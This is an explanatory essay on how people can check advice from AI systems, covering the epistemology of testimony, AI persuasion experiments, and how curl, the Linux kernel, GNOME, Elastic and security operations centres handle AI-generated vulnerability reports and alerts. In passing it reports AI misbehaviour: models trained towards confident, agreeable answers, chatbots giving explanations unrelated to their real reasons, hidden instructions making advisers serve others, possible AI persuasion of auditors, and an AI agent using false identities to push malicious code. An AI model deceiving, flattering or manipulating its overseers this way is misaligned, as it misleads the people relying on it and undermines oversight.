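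When nobody knows the right answer, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a partial substitute, which is to use behavioural tests to find out how far the support for a recommendation extends. Some recommendations have no support in the situation at hand, and some have support only under certain more detailed versions of it. Others hold throughout the situation, or even beyond it. Suppose AI-Hire recommends an applicant but changes its verdict when the recruiter adds that the job involves travel. She then knows that the verdict depends on a detail she had left out. A stable verdict may still be wrong, and the paper distinguishes support from correctness.

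### Trusting by default

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people may believe a source with no track record, such as a new colleague or a new program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, in the tradition of David Hume, think a hearer needs positive reasons to believe that the speaker is reliable. Non-reductionists, in the tradition of Thomas Reid, think a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a sign that it is false.

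Reductionists and non-reductionists both face awkward cases. A traveller who asks a passer-by for directions to a hotel in a strange city seems entitled to believe the answer despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by, which is a problem for reductionists. Non-reductionists have trouble with the case of a notebook, apparently in English, that a group of aliens drops in the street. Someone picks it up and reads that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Believing this would be rash, even though there is no particular sign that it is false.

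Reid thought people could trust each other partly because humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth. That reason doesn't automatically apply to a program, so it seems fair to give a stranger slightly more initial trust than an untested chatbot.

This advantage disappears once there is evidence that the machine is reliable. If someone has checked 2,000 of AI-Hire's verdicts and found few mistakes, the recruiter has the positive reasons for trust that even a reductionist requires. She may then have better grounds for trusting AI-Hire than for trusting a colleague on their first day.

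A reviewer who accepts non-reductionism should still check human advice. Some of its defenders require hearers to stay alert for signs of error, which is what reviewers are appointed to do. The encyclopedia also describes an objection from social psychology, that people are poor at noticing false testimony. Others dispute the evidence, but if it is sound, trusting colleagues by default is risky too.

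### Whether a machine can give testimony

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine can't testify at all. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means committing yourself to defend it and to act accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave hasn't asserted it. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red may be a good detector, but nobody can hold it to account for a mistake. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like the parrot's squawk, and gives people no reason to believe anything until a person vouches for it.

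Others disagree. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends a kind of technological testimony that is not modelled on human speakers. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects comparisons with both testimony and instruments. A chatbot differs from an instrument because it gives people sentences with content rather than signs to read. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat AI systems as informants about facts, except when the systems report on their own inner states.

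The dispute over whether machines can give testimony makes only a limited difference to a reviewer. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person with a record of sound judgment may vouch for a machine after seeing it work reliably over time, even without a full explanation of how it works. Someone who believes machines can give testimony would presumably want similar evidence. The main practical difference is that, for Sparrow and Flenady, the person who vouched can't pass responsibility to the machine when it is wrong.

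The lecture slides *Credible LLMs* (2025) ask whether expert advice should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them. A recruiter who lets AI-Hire's verdict replace her own reasons has stopped reviewing. If she adds the verdict to her reasons, she has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, a mistake the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made.

### Mistakes in good prose

People who can write like physicists have usually learned some physics, so a reader can treat the style as a modest sign of knowledge. Magnus points out that this inference doesn't hold for chatbots, because they can write like physicists whether or not the physics is right.

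The problem seems to persist in newer systems. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that training models on people's ratings pushes them towards confident replies, probably because raters find those more helpful. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), users tend to trust answers more when they are fluent, extensive and human-sounding, even if the facts are unreliable.

Some people also give wrong advice fluently, but a reviewer who has worked with a colleague for years can often tell when that colleague is guessing.

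Fluency is mainly a reason to check AI advice differently, because spending longer rereading a smooth paragraph probably won't expose its errors. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that language models preserve the general patterns of human writing better than its sources, its exact wording and the facts that would undermine a claim. If so, reviewers should start with the quotations, references and exceptions. For example, a lawyer would read the cited judgment before assessing the argument that relies on it.

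### Whether persuasiveness counts as evidence

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give reviewers reason to distrust the feeling that advice must be good because the adviser argued for it well. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

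The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, while the AI systems moved it by about 12.9 points on the same comparison. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15p more than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

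The AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, the systems made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that much of the AI's persuasive advantage comes from the quantity of information it provides.

That is plausible, but the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims at the same time. Training also raised the debaters' number of claims by 1.6, or 54%, which implies they ended up making fewer than five per conversation. If the number of claims explained everything, the slowed-down AI, which made 12, should have beaten them.

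The more important result for reviewers is that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

In a rough calculation from Jones and colleagues' success rates for true and false answers, being persuaded by one of the study's human advisers doubled the odds that the answer was true, while being persuaded by GPT-5 raised them by only about a quarter. If an answer is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the probability that it is true rises to 66% after a human adviser persuades you and to 55% after GPT-5 does. The experiment was too small to establish this difference, but neither probability is high enough to justify approving a medical treatment.

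Reviewers should therefore give very little weight to how persuasive advice is, especially when it comes from an AI. An argument can still be good evidence if the reviewer has checked its steps. A colleague's conviction may also be stronger evidence than that of the debaters in Hackenburg et al., who had a financial reason to sound convinced.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a reviewer who has to approve a loan the same afternoon must decide before the effect has had time to fade.

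### One mistake in many places

Suppose AI-Hire reads "since 2019" on a résumé as one year of experience. Every applicant who writes it that way may lose credit for several years of experience at every company that uses the program. Ms Schmid could make the same mistake, but it would affect only the résumés she reads.

Identical copies of a program share their faults almost by definition, and different language models share many errors too. People can also share a mistake, for example if 40 recruiters learn a wrong rule from the same training manual. But a chatbot's errors may be harder to trace than a manual's, because its answers can change with the wording of the question.

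Because an AI tool can repeat the same error in many cases, the first error that someone finds justifies more effort. If a misread date costs €500 per applicant and affects 300 applicants, finding the cause is worth up to €150,000. The recruiter should also search for every résumé that contains "since", whereas after an error by Ms Schmid she would talk to her and perhaps recheck her recent work.

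### More advice than anyone can check

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI systems wrote replies of 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. If a reviewer needed two minutes to verify each factual claim, checking the AI's 37 claims would take an hour and a quarter, compared with the 14 minutes that the conversation typically lasted.

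People can also overwhelm a reviewer with material. A company in a lawsuit might hand over 10,000 pages, hoping nobody will find the important one. But that takes money or staff, whereas a chatbot lets anyone do it cheaply.

When there is a lot of advice to review, the reviewer has reason to choose what to read before starting and to have the adviser do some of the work. The reviewer could ask for the two or three facts on which the recommendation depends and check those. Volume alone does not justify spending more time on each claim, and there is usually less time available.

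### Nobody to hold responsible

A colleague who gives careless advice may lose a promotion, and a surveyor may lose a lawsuit, but AI-Hire has no career to damage. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, argues that people who assert something publicly should stake some reputation on it, so that others can track how reliable they are. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024) warns that people may judge human advisers partly by their moral responsibility, a criterion that may not apply to AI.

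However, the company that sells AI-Hire has a reputation to lose, while an anonymous stranger on the internet risks almost nothing by giving bad advice. Responsibility also doesn't always improve advice. A surveyor who is afraid of being sued may recommend replacing a roof that would have lasted another 20 years.

The lack of personal liability therefore doesn't show that AI advice needs more checking. But it does mean an organisation should decide who will answer for the advice before anyone acts on it. That person needs to be able to assess whether the system works. Sparrow and Flenady warn that organisations may otherwise unfairly blame people for claims they had no way to verify.

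### Asking for the real reasons

A chatbot will usually give a reason when a recruiter asks why it rejected an applicant, but that reason may have little to do with what produced the rejection. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the standard denials chatbots give when asked whether they are conscious. The wording was almost absent from the huge text collection used in early training but common in the small set of example dialogues used later.

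Šekrst argues, roughly, that such a self-report counts as evidence only if its words refer to a real state of the model and that state helped cause them. The same test seems reasonable for ordinary advice. If a chatbot explains that it rejected someone because of a gap in employment, the gap may have influenced the verdict, or the explanation may just be standard wording for rejection letters.

Pressing a chatbot harder is not a reliable check either. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) challenged models with prompts that disputed their knowledge or asked them to trust the user instead, and reports that the outcome on the same topic can differ between the two. A chatbot withdrawing its advice under pressure is therefore only weak evidence that the advice was wrong.

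People don't always know their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. But a colleague can usually remember which documents she read, and her answers can show whether she understood them.

Reviewers should therefore ask AI systems for evidence they can verify elsewhere, such as the line in the résumé where the gap appears. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) similarly argues that linking a model to documents, procedural checks and accountable people can improve the advice, even if this doesn't give the model any understanding of its own.

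### A track record that expires

Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because a company can change them between conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the model. Some of their AI systems made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A good record with one model is therefore little evidence that its replacement will be accurate.

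Ms Schmid is unlikely to become much worse at reading dates overnight, although people change too, and a firm may send a different consultant each year.

This difference favours the machine in one way, because it is easy to retest. The recruiter can keep 60 old résumés with known answers and run them through AI-Hire after each update. If the error rate has risen from 5% to 15%, she should expect about nine mistakes instead of three. Ms Schmid is harder to retest, because she might remember the résumés and would probably resent being tested. If the supplier doesn't announce its updates, the recruiter has to repeat the test regularly. She needs to check individual verdicts more closely only while she is waiting for a test result or after a bad one.

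### Hidden aims

An AI adviser may serve the interests of somebody other than the person it advises. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their systems to defend a position, and participants couldn't see those instructions. A shop could similarly instruct its chatbot to recommend the most profitable washing machine. AI companies could also influence many people at once by deciding which positions their models argue for.

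A model can also mislead without any such instruction. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* notes that developers optimise models to suit users' preferences, which may lead to agreeable answers that reinforce what people already believe. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the more serious possibility that AI systems with their own aims could use persuasion on the people who audit them. Their experiments don't test this, because the systems were following instructions.

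AI advice can serve hidden aims, as can advice from brokers and salespeople, and the usual precautions work for both. The buyer should find out who profits from the recommendation, get independent evidence and make a few random checks. A specific reason to suspect a conflict of interest justifies extra checking, whether the adviser is a person or a program. With a program, the buyer should also ask who wrote its instructions.

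### When the label is wrong

Reviewers often don't know whether a person or a machine gave the advice. Hackenburg and colleagues had to disable copying and pasting to stop their human persuaders from using AI-written text, and few offices could do that. Even a correct label may not make people more careful. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

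A policy of checking AI advice more strictly also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. If Ms Schmid admits that a chatbot drafted her verdict and a colleague keeps quiet about doing the same, hers gets the stricter review because she was honest. The policy can also be unfair to people who didn't use AI. Someone whose own report is dismissed as AI-written has a real complaint, whatever we owe to machines. *The Inconsistency Critique* compares dismissing a source because of its category with testimonial injustice, which means giving speakers too little credit because of prejudice.

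Many verdicts are now partly human and partly AI-generated. If Ms Schmid asks a chatbot for a first opinion and then reads the résumé herself, asking her what she checked is more useful than labelling her verdict "human" or "AI". The relevant track record is also the one she has when using the chatbot, which may be better or worse than her record without it.

These problems are much smaller if reviewers base their procedure on the features of the advice. A rule such as "open every cited source" works whether Ms Schmid or a chatbot found the source, and nobody has to disclose that they used AI. Reviewers still need to know about the software for some purposes, such as repeating a test after an update or searching for other copies of an error.

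General suspicion of AI advice also leads reviewers to reject good advice. If 5% of AI-Hire's verdicts are wrong and the AI label makes the recruiter equally more likely to reject any of them, she rejects 19 more good verdicts for every extra wrong one she stops. She would do better to compare the dates in AI-Hire's verdict with those on the résumé, since that check would make her much more likely to reject a wrong verdict than a right one.

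## How do software projects check AI-generated vulnerability reports?

People who maintain free software now get much of their security advice from reporters who use AI. Their projects' responses have ranged from banning such advice to ignoring whether AI was used.

The advice here is a vulnerability report, which tells a software project's maintainers about a fault that an attacker could exploit, for example to read someone's files. The *Security bugs* guide for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, lists what every report needs: the affected versions, a description of the problem, the conditions that trigger it and a way to reproduce it. Reporters have traditionally sent these reports privately, so that maintainers could publish a fix before attackers learned of the fault.

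Maintainers then triage the report by deciding whether the fault exists, whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and how serious it is. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, he writes that assessing a good report means reading protocol specifications and code, trying to reproduce the fault on different builds, and questioning the reporter. The team typically needed 36 hours to conclude that a report described a security problem. It then had to agree on the severity with the reporter, who usually thought the fault was much worse than the team did.

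### What a false report costs

Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report to curl occupies three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, which adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. Some of his colleagues have only about three hours a week for curl, so one false report can use up all the time a volunteer has for the project that week. The person who sent it may have spent a minute asking a chatbot to find a security hole and forwarding the answer.

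Finding something to report used to take effort, which limited the number of reports. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg described what happened when it no longer did. Stenberg's favourite example is a May 2025 report about an attack on HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. It included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing while it runs. But the supposedly faulty function didn't exist, and the debugger output was invented. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it.

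Maintainers can dismiss crude reports within minutes, but long, well-presented ones take much more work because someone has to disprove them. A chatbot that writes better without finding more real faults therefore makes the maintainers' work harder.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take engineers 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. Contrast Security is a security vendor and has an interest in making unfiltered scans look expensive, but even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

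### How curl's reports got worse and then better

In April 2019, curl began paying a bug bounty for each confirmed vulnerability reported through HackerOne, a platform that handles security reports. Over the next five and a half years, about 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities.

The share of curl's vulnerability reports that were valid fell below 5% in 2025, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). About 20% of the reports submitted by July that year were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and he suspected that AI had misled the writers of many others. If three maintainers each spend an hour on every report, they work 20 hours in total per real vulnerability when 15% of reports are valid, and 60 hours when 5% are.

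Stenberg first added a question to the submission form asking whether reporters had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, but then people stopped admitting it because it could only count against them. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped a little. People also suggested charging a fee for each report, but he thought this would deter some reporters with real findings and create more administration.

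At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. It also left HackerOne and asked people to report privately through GitHub, a site where projects store and discuss their code. In early February, Stenberg said that, based on the first data, ending the bounty might not make much difference. In March, the project returned to HackerOne because GitHub's reporting system wasn't good enough, but it still didn't offer a bounty.

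From then on, a larger share of the reports described real vulnerabilities. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg put that share at 15–16%, although almost every report now involved AI. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. At these rates, a period that used to bring 100 reports and fewer than five vulnerabilities now brought 200 reports and about 31 vulnerabilities. By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. The bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years.

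Good reports also exhausted the maintainers. Stenberg wrote in his October slides that each report takes hours or days to assess, and that better ones take longer. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could recover. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg wrote that the break was possibly their best decision in a long while, though he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited from it.

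### Real faults with the wrong label

The maintainers have also checked the results of two scans made with tools from the AI company Anthropic. The first used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from the public because it was so good at finding security faults. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that only one was real. Extracts in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* show how the team spent hours reducing the list. Three findings described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and another was an ordinary bug.

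In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important free software, reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities to curl at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the curl team's initial verdicts, which are in the table. The table also includes the verdicts on the Mythos scan and the early bounty reports.

| Source of the reports | Claimed | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
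| Bounty reporters, 2019–2024 | 477 | 73 | 92 | 311 |
| Mythos scan, spring 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

In the November scan, 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something that needed fixing, a far higher share than among the 477 bounty reports, one of which the team had not yet decided on. But only five of the scanner's findings were vulnerabilities. A maintainer could reasonably trust the scanner to find faults, but should check whether they are as serious as it reports.

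The scanner's good record on faults would not have justified skipping the other check either. One finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported.

People could also make the opposite mistake about the Mythos result and take a short list of findings to mean that little is wrong. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities that a community effort had found. One had been in the code for 25 years, so the Mythos scan presumably missed it. Ending the search after one confirmed finding would have been an omission error.

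### Why curl's figures don't compare AI with people

The fall to 5% and the earlier 15% can't be treated as the error rates of AI and people respectively, because nobody assigned reporters to work with or without AI. The 2025 reports came partly from people who wanted money and didn't understand what they were sending. In 2026, curl ended the bounty and changed platforms twice while the AI tools improved, so the recovery has several overlapping possible causes.

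Stenberg also has to guess which reporters used AI, mostly from excessive length, politeness and faultless English. He can spot clumsy use more easily than careful use, so the reports he calls AI slop are a biased sample of AI-assisted reports. Once nearly every report involved AI, he had hardly any written without it for comparison. The team also now requires more before it calls something a low-severity vulnerability, so the scanner's 11% might have been higher under the old rules.

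The fall in the success rate in 2025 may not be entirely due to AI. Stenberg suggests that earlier researchers might already have found the easy vulnerabilities. HackerOne's data also showed no meaningful increase in reports to other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node. People reporting to those projects could use the same chatbots and also hoped for money, so neither AI nor the bounty fully explains the surge in reports to curl.

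Better tools probably explain much of the recovery. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and Python, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, and they are unlikely to have all just changed their bounties. This was an informal poll on social media, so people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer. But Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, also dates the change to spring 2026 and credits better models.

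Whatever the causes, the share of AI-assisted reports to curl that described real vulnerabilities at least tripled within months. A maintainer who had learned in 2025 to dismiss any report that sounded like a chatbot would have rejected dozens of real vulnerabilities in 2026.

### What a working reproducer settles

GitHub, which runs its own bounty program, responded to weak reports in May 2026 by announcing rules that require better evidence, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Reporters must validate AI-assisted findings before sending them, and a complete report must include a working proof of concept that shows a concrete effect on security. GitHub closes reports about types of problems it has already listed as ineligible, which can damage the reporter's reputation score on HackerOne.

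Requiring a reproducer makes the person reporting a fault do part of the checking. It also gives maintainers evidence strong enough that, by Bayes' rule, the source of the report matters much less. But someone still has to run the reproducer. The invented HTTP/3 report included a proof of concept and fooled Stenberg for a while.

A real reproducer can make triage very fast. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a fault in curl that she had found with OSS Scanner. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could take control of a program uploading a file to it. Tong supplied a complete test environment, and the curl team confirmed the vulnerability within hours, as Stenberg writes in *A UAF turned RCE*. He rated it one of curl's worst in a long time. The team could watch the attack happen, so it didn't need to decide how far to trust AI.

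The November scan's findings also came with reproducers, but four in five were ordinary bugs. A reproducer can show that curl misbehaves when someone combines three obscure options in a strange order, but not that any real program combines them that way or that an attacker would gain anything. Stenberg complains that AI models keep producing such combinations. A reproducer is therefore strong evidence of a fault but often weak evidence that the fault is a vulnerability, which is presumably why GitHub also asks for proof of the effect.

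The kernel's developers argue in their guide that a fault nobody can reproduce isn't exploitable, and so by definition isn't a security bug. That goes too far, because some faults depend on rare timing, and a more skilled attacker may be able to trigger one that the reporter couldn't. But it makes sense to give reporters the work of reproducing a fault, and doing so is fairer than it used to be. Stenberg says that writing a reproducer was once one of the hardest parts of a report and now takes "a prompt or two". If a tool can usually write one for a real fault, its failure to do so is also better evidence that the fault isn't real.

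Maintainers can fully automate some checks. About 200 automated jobs test each proposed change to curl's code, and Stenberg sees no need for a person to look at a change until those jobs pass. No equivalent test exists for a claim that some behaviour is dangerous, which may be why AI-written code has caused curl far less trouble than AI-written reports.

### Whether AI reports should have their own rules

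The GNOME project, which makes a desktop for Linux, applies the same rules to every report, whether or not the reporter used AI. Michael Catanzaro, who managed its security reports until November 2026, explained why in Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window*. He said reporters rarely disclose that they used AI, and although it is usually obvious, he didn't want to have to guess. He also said reports made without AI had become too rare to be worth designing rules for. From August 2026, he published every report within 30 days instead of 90.

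The kernel's developers treat bugs found with AI differently mainly in terms of secrecy. Since May 2026, anyone who finds a bug with AI has had to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug at once, often on the same day. If anything, this rule assumes the reports are right rather than doubting them, since attackers gain nothing from discovering a bug that doesn't exist.

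To check validity, the developers require a reproducer from everyone, and warn that a report deserves serious doubt if an AI tool can't produce a working one. In *Documentation*, a note with the change that added this warning, Tarreau (2026) explains that unverified reports often lack context and speculate about the damage. Reports by people who have verified the problem and the fix usually meet the standard. So Willy Tarreau, who wrote the rules, cares more about whether someone has checked a report than whether AI helped to write it. In his cover letter for the same set of changes, he attributes the idea that AI findings are public to the developers Linus Torvalds and Greg Kroah-Hartman.

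The developers rewrote the guide in November 2026 to make the procedure clearer. According to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, someone who finds a bug with AI now posts the fix and a description publicly, without explaining how to exploit the bug. They send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, reports that public fixes go through automated tests and reviews that private ones miss. Maintainers should ignore the frightening tone of many AI reports and "just stick to technical facts".

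This rule depends on reporters being honest about using AI, as curl's failed question did. Curl's reporters risked a ban, whereas the kernel's developers promise not to blame anyone who follows the procedure. However, a reporter who wants a fault kept secret still has a reason to lie about using AI.

Catanzaro objected in July that the kernel's approach was too harsh on maintainers, who might feel pressure to rush a fix. This is a real drawback, since a rushed fix can create another vulnerability. The pressure is smaller if the reporter supplies a tested fix, as the kernel's developers ask. Whether the rule is worth that pressure depends on how often attackers find the same faults, and the developers cite only the security team's experience as evidence of this.

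Since 26 October 2026, curl has also handled most vulnerabilities in public, based on their severity rather than their source. Reporters submit low- and medium-severity faults openly and more serious ones privately. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess the public reports and notice weak fixes. He accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit these faults. Reporters don't have to say whether they used AI, so the rule doesn't depend on their honesty about it.

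Some GNOME projects ban all AI-generated content in reports. Catanzaro said he would stop forwarding security reports to these projects. Instead, he would close the reports in GNOME's central tracker and tell the maintainers that the reports existed. Maintainers can't open confidential reports in that tracker, so they might know that someone had reported a vulnerability but not what it was. He asked these projects to make an exception to their bans.

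People have urged Stenberg to ignore AI reports too, often because they object to AI on ethical grounds. He replies in *"ignore the slop"* that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it leaves users exposed. A ban is easier to defend for AI-generated code or documentation, because a project is usually no worse off after refusing a contribution.

### Ten reports of the same fault

In March 2026, Tarreau said that the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most were sound, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. But people were running the same tools on the same code and sending the same faults to a private list, where they couldn't see each other's reports. Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". OpenSSL, a widely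 used encryption library, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to about 70.

Ten reports from people who used the same model may amount to one piece of evidence, so repetition may not confirm that a fault is real. Maintainers would learn more from running one reproducer, a test meant to trigger the reported fault, than from the other nine reports. Sorting duplicates still takes time because someone has to establish that two long, differently worded reports describe the same fault. Handling reports publicly helps because reporters can check whether someone has already reported the same fault.

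### What a reporter's record is worth

Rules that apply to everyone can be hard on people who have earned trust. Shubham Shah, a security researcher, told Help Net Security that companies now take much longer to deal with legitimate reports, and that some don't distinguish him from someone with no credibility. He said he couldn't see himself continuing to send them his best work.

A reporter's track record is useful evidence. Five people earned 44 of curl's first 69 bounties, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, earned 25, so it would be sensible to read a new report from him first. But most reports to curl come from first-time reporters, often using pseudonyms, so the team usually has no record to consult. A friendly stranger may also be an AI agent. In the UK AI Security Institute case of August 2026, an AI agent used false identities to urge a project to accept malicious code, which a maintainer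 rejected.

### An AI system that sorts the reports

Elastic, a company that makes search software, uses AI to triage the vulnerability reports it receives. In the first half of 2026, it received over 1,390 reports through HackerOne, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to review a typical report, so reviewing them all by hand would take about 700 to 1,400 hours.

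HackerOne's AI filters the reports first. Claude, Anthropic's model, then takes each remaining report through the eight stages listed in Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*. The most important stage is checking who could realistically carry out the attack and whether they would gain anything they didn't already have. For example, a fault that lets administrators read files they can already open is of little use to an attacker.

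The system also uses base rates for each category of vulnerability rather than for human and AI reporters, so Elastic doesn't have to guess who wrote a report. Elastic's engineers accept over half of the reports in some categories and fewer than one in ten in others, and the system requires more evidence in the categories with low acceptance rates.

A separate AI review then tries to refute the analysis. About 70% of reports fail by this stage. If a report seems worth reproducing, the system follows the reporter's steps on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. The machine holds no useful passwords, because the steps could be an attack. A typical report costs about $2 to check. A person makes the final decision on each one.

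Elastic tested the system on 764 reports whose outcomes it already knew, and the system agreed with the engineers 85% of the time. These figures come from Elastic's own article, which also promotes the Elastic product that runs the system. The engineers had adjusted the rules using all of the company's reports, more than 3,300 in total. If those included the 764, the system had an advantage it won't have with new reports.

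The 85% agreement rate also doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the system misses. Suppose the engineers had rejected 80% of the 764 reports. A program that rejected every report would then agree with them 80% of the time but find no vulnerabilities. The real system disagreed with the engineers on about 115 reports, and it matters whether these were mostly worthless reports it passed on or real ones it dismissed.

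Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the system was right, because if an engineer had wrongly dismissed a vulnerability, the system would be counted as correct for dismissing it too. Engineers now see the system's recommendation before they decide, so future agreement may partly reflect its influence on them. Leaving the final decision to engineers protects Elastic only if they re-examine the evidence, which reduces the time the system saves.

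### Whether finding faults is still the hard part

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers no longer owe reporters special treatment. Maintainers used to answer reports quickly and give credit, he writes, because reporters offered rare insight and kept quiet until a fix was ready. Now maintainers and attackers can run models that find the same faults. The ability to tell which findings are real is scarce, and strangers can't help much with that because maintainers have no reason to rely on their judgment. Maintainers might learn about as much by running a model themselves as by reading the reports they receive.

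He admits in a footnote that not everyone has access to such models yet, but expects freely available ones to catch up within one to three months. He also changed his mind while writing. A few days earlier, he had argued that curl's month without reports went too far.

Curl's experience supports much of this argument, since its maintainers have plenty of findings but too little time. But Tong's report counts against it, because people had been running AI tools on curl for months before she reported one of its worst faults in years. Serious discoveries may therefore still be scarce. She also helped the team assess the fault by sending evidence they could test without trusting her judgment.

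Valsorda thinks attackers probably have the same difficulty as maintainers in sorting real findings from false ones. The task is easier for attackers, though, because they can try findings until one works and ignore the rest, while a maintainer who ignores the rest may leave a vulnerability in the software. His point is strongest for findings like the 36 ordinary bugs in the November scan, which were real faults but still needed someone who knew curl well to decide whether they were dangerous.

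## How do security analysts check AI advice during incidents?

A security analyst may be dealing with an attack that is already under way, while a software maintainer can usually leave a vulnerability report until the next morning. Analysts work in security operations centres (SOCs), teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks. Detection software raises an alert when something looks suspicious, such as a laptop contacting an address linked to malware. An analyst then closes the alert, passes it to a more experienced colleague or acts on it, for example by cutting the laptop off from the network.

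*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Google in which an attacker guessed a weak password and installed malware on a machine. The malware began probing for other targets before analysts shut the machine down. A slower check would have given the malware more time to search. But most alerts are false alarms, and shutting down a healthy server can be expensive.

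The checking rule for the oak buyer left out the cost of waiting. Suppose an alert about a laptop has a 30% chance of being real, and an attacker would do another €1,000 of damage during a ten-minute check. Checking first then costs €300 on average. If isolating the laptop needlessly costs €200 in lost work, then isolating it at once costs 0.7 × €200, or €140, on average, so the analyst should isolate it and check afterwards. For a payment server that loses €20,000 when taken offline, isolating at once costs €14,000 on average, so the analyst should check first.

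### One alert, step by step

In a February 2026 workshop paper, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an AI agent they built for a university security operations centre (SOC) where students work as first-level analysts. The agent reads an alert, searches the SOC's records and writes a report with a verdict and recommendations. An analyst reviews the report and can ask for more work.

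One alert from November 2025 concerned a computer that had contacted an outside server over an encrypted connection. The traffic matched a known pattern for a command-and-control server, which attackers use to send orders to infected machines. The agent searched the network logs and looked up the server's domain name on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security products. The agent then identified the computer and its owner from three more sets of records. It concluded that the computer was probably infected and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

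| The agent's claim | Evidence it gathered | What an analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| The computer contacted the server | Lines from two log systems | Run the same searches and read the raw lines |
| The computer belongs to a particular person | Address and device records | Compare the times, then ask the owner |
| The domain is a "confirmed" attack server | 17 of 95 products on VirusTotal flagged it | Read what those products found, and when |
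| The contact pattern is malicious | Repeated connections | Look for regular intervals in the logs |
| The computer is probably infected | The four claims above | Inspect its programs and files, and the owner's recent logins |

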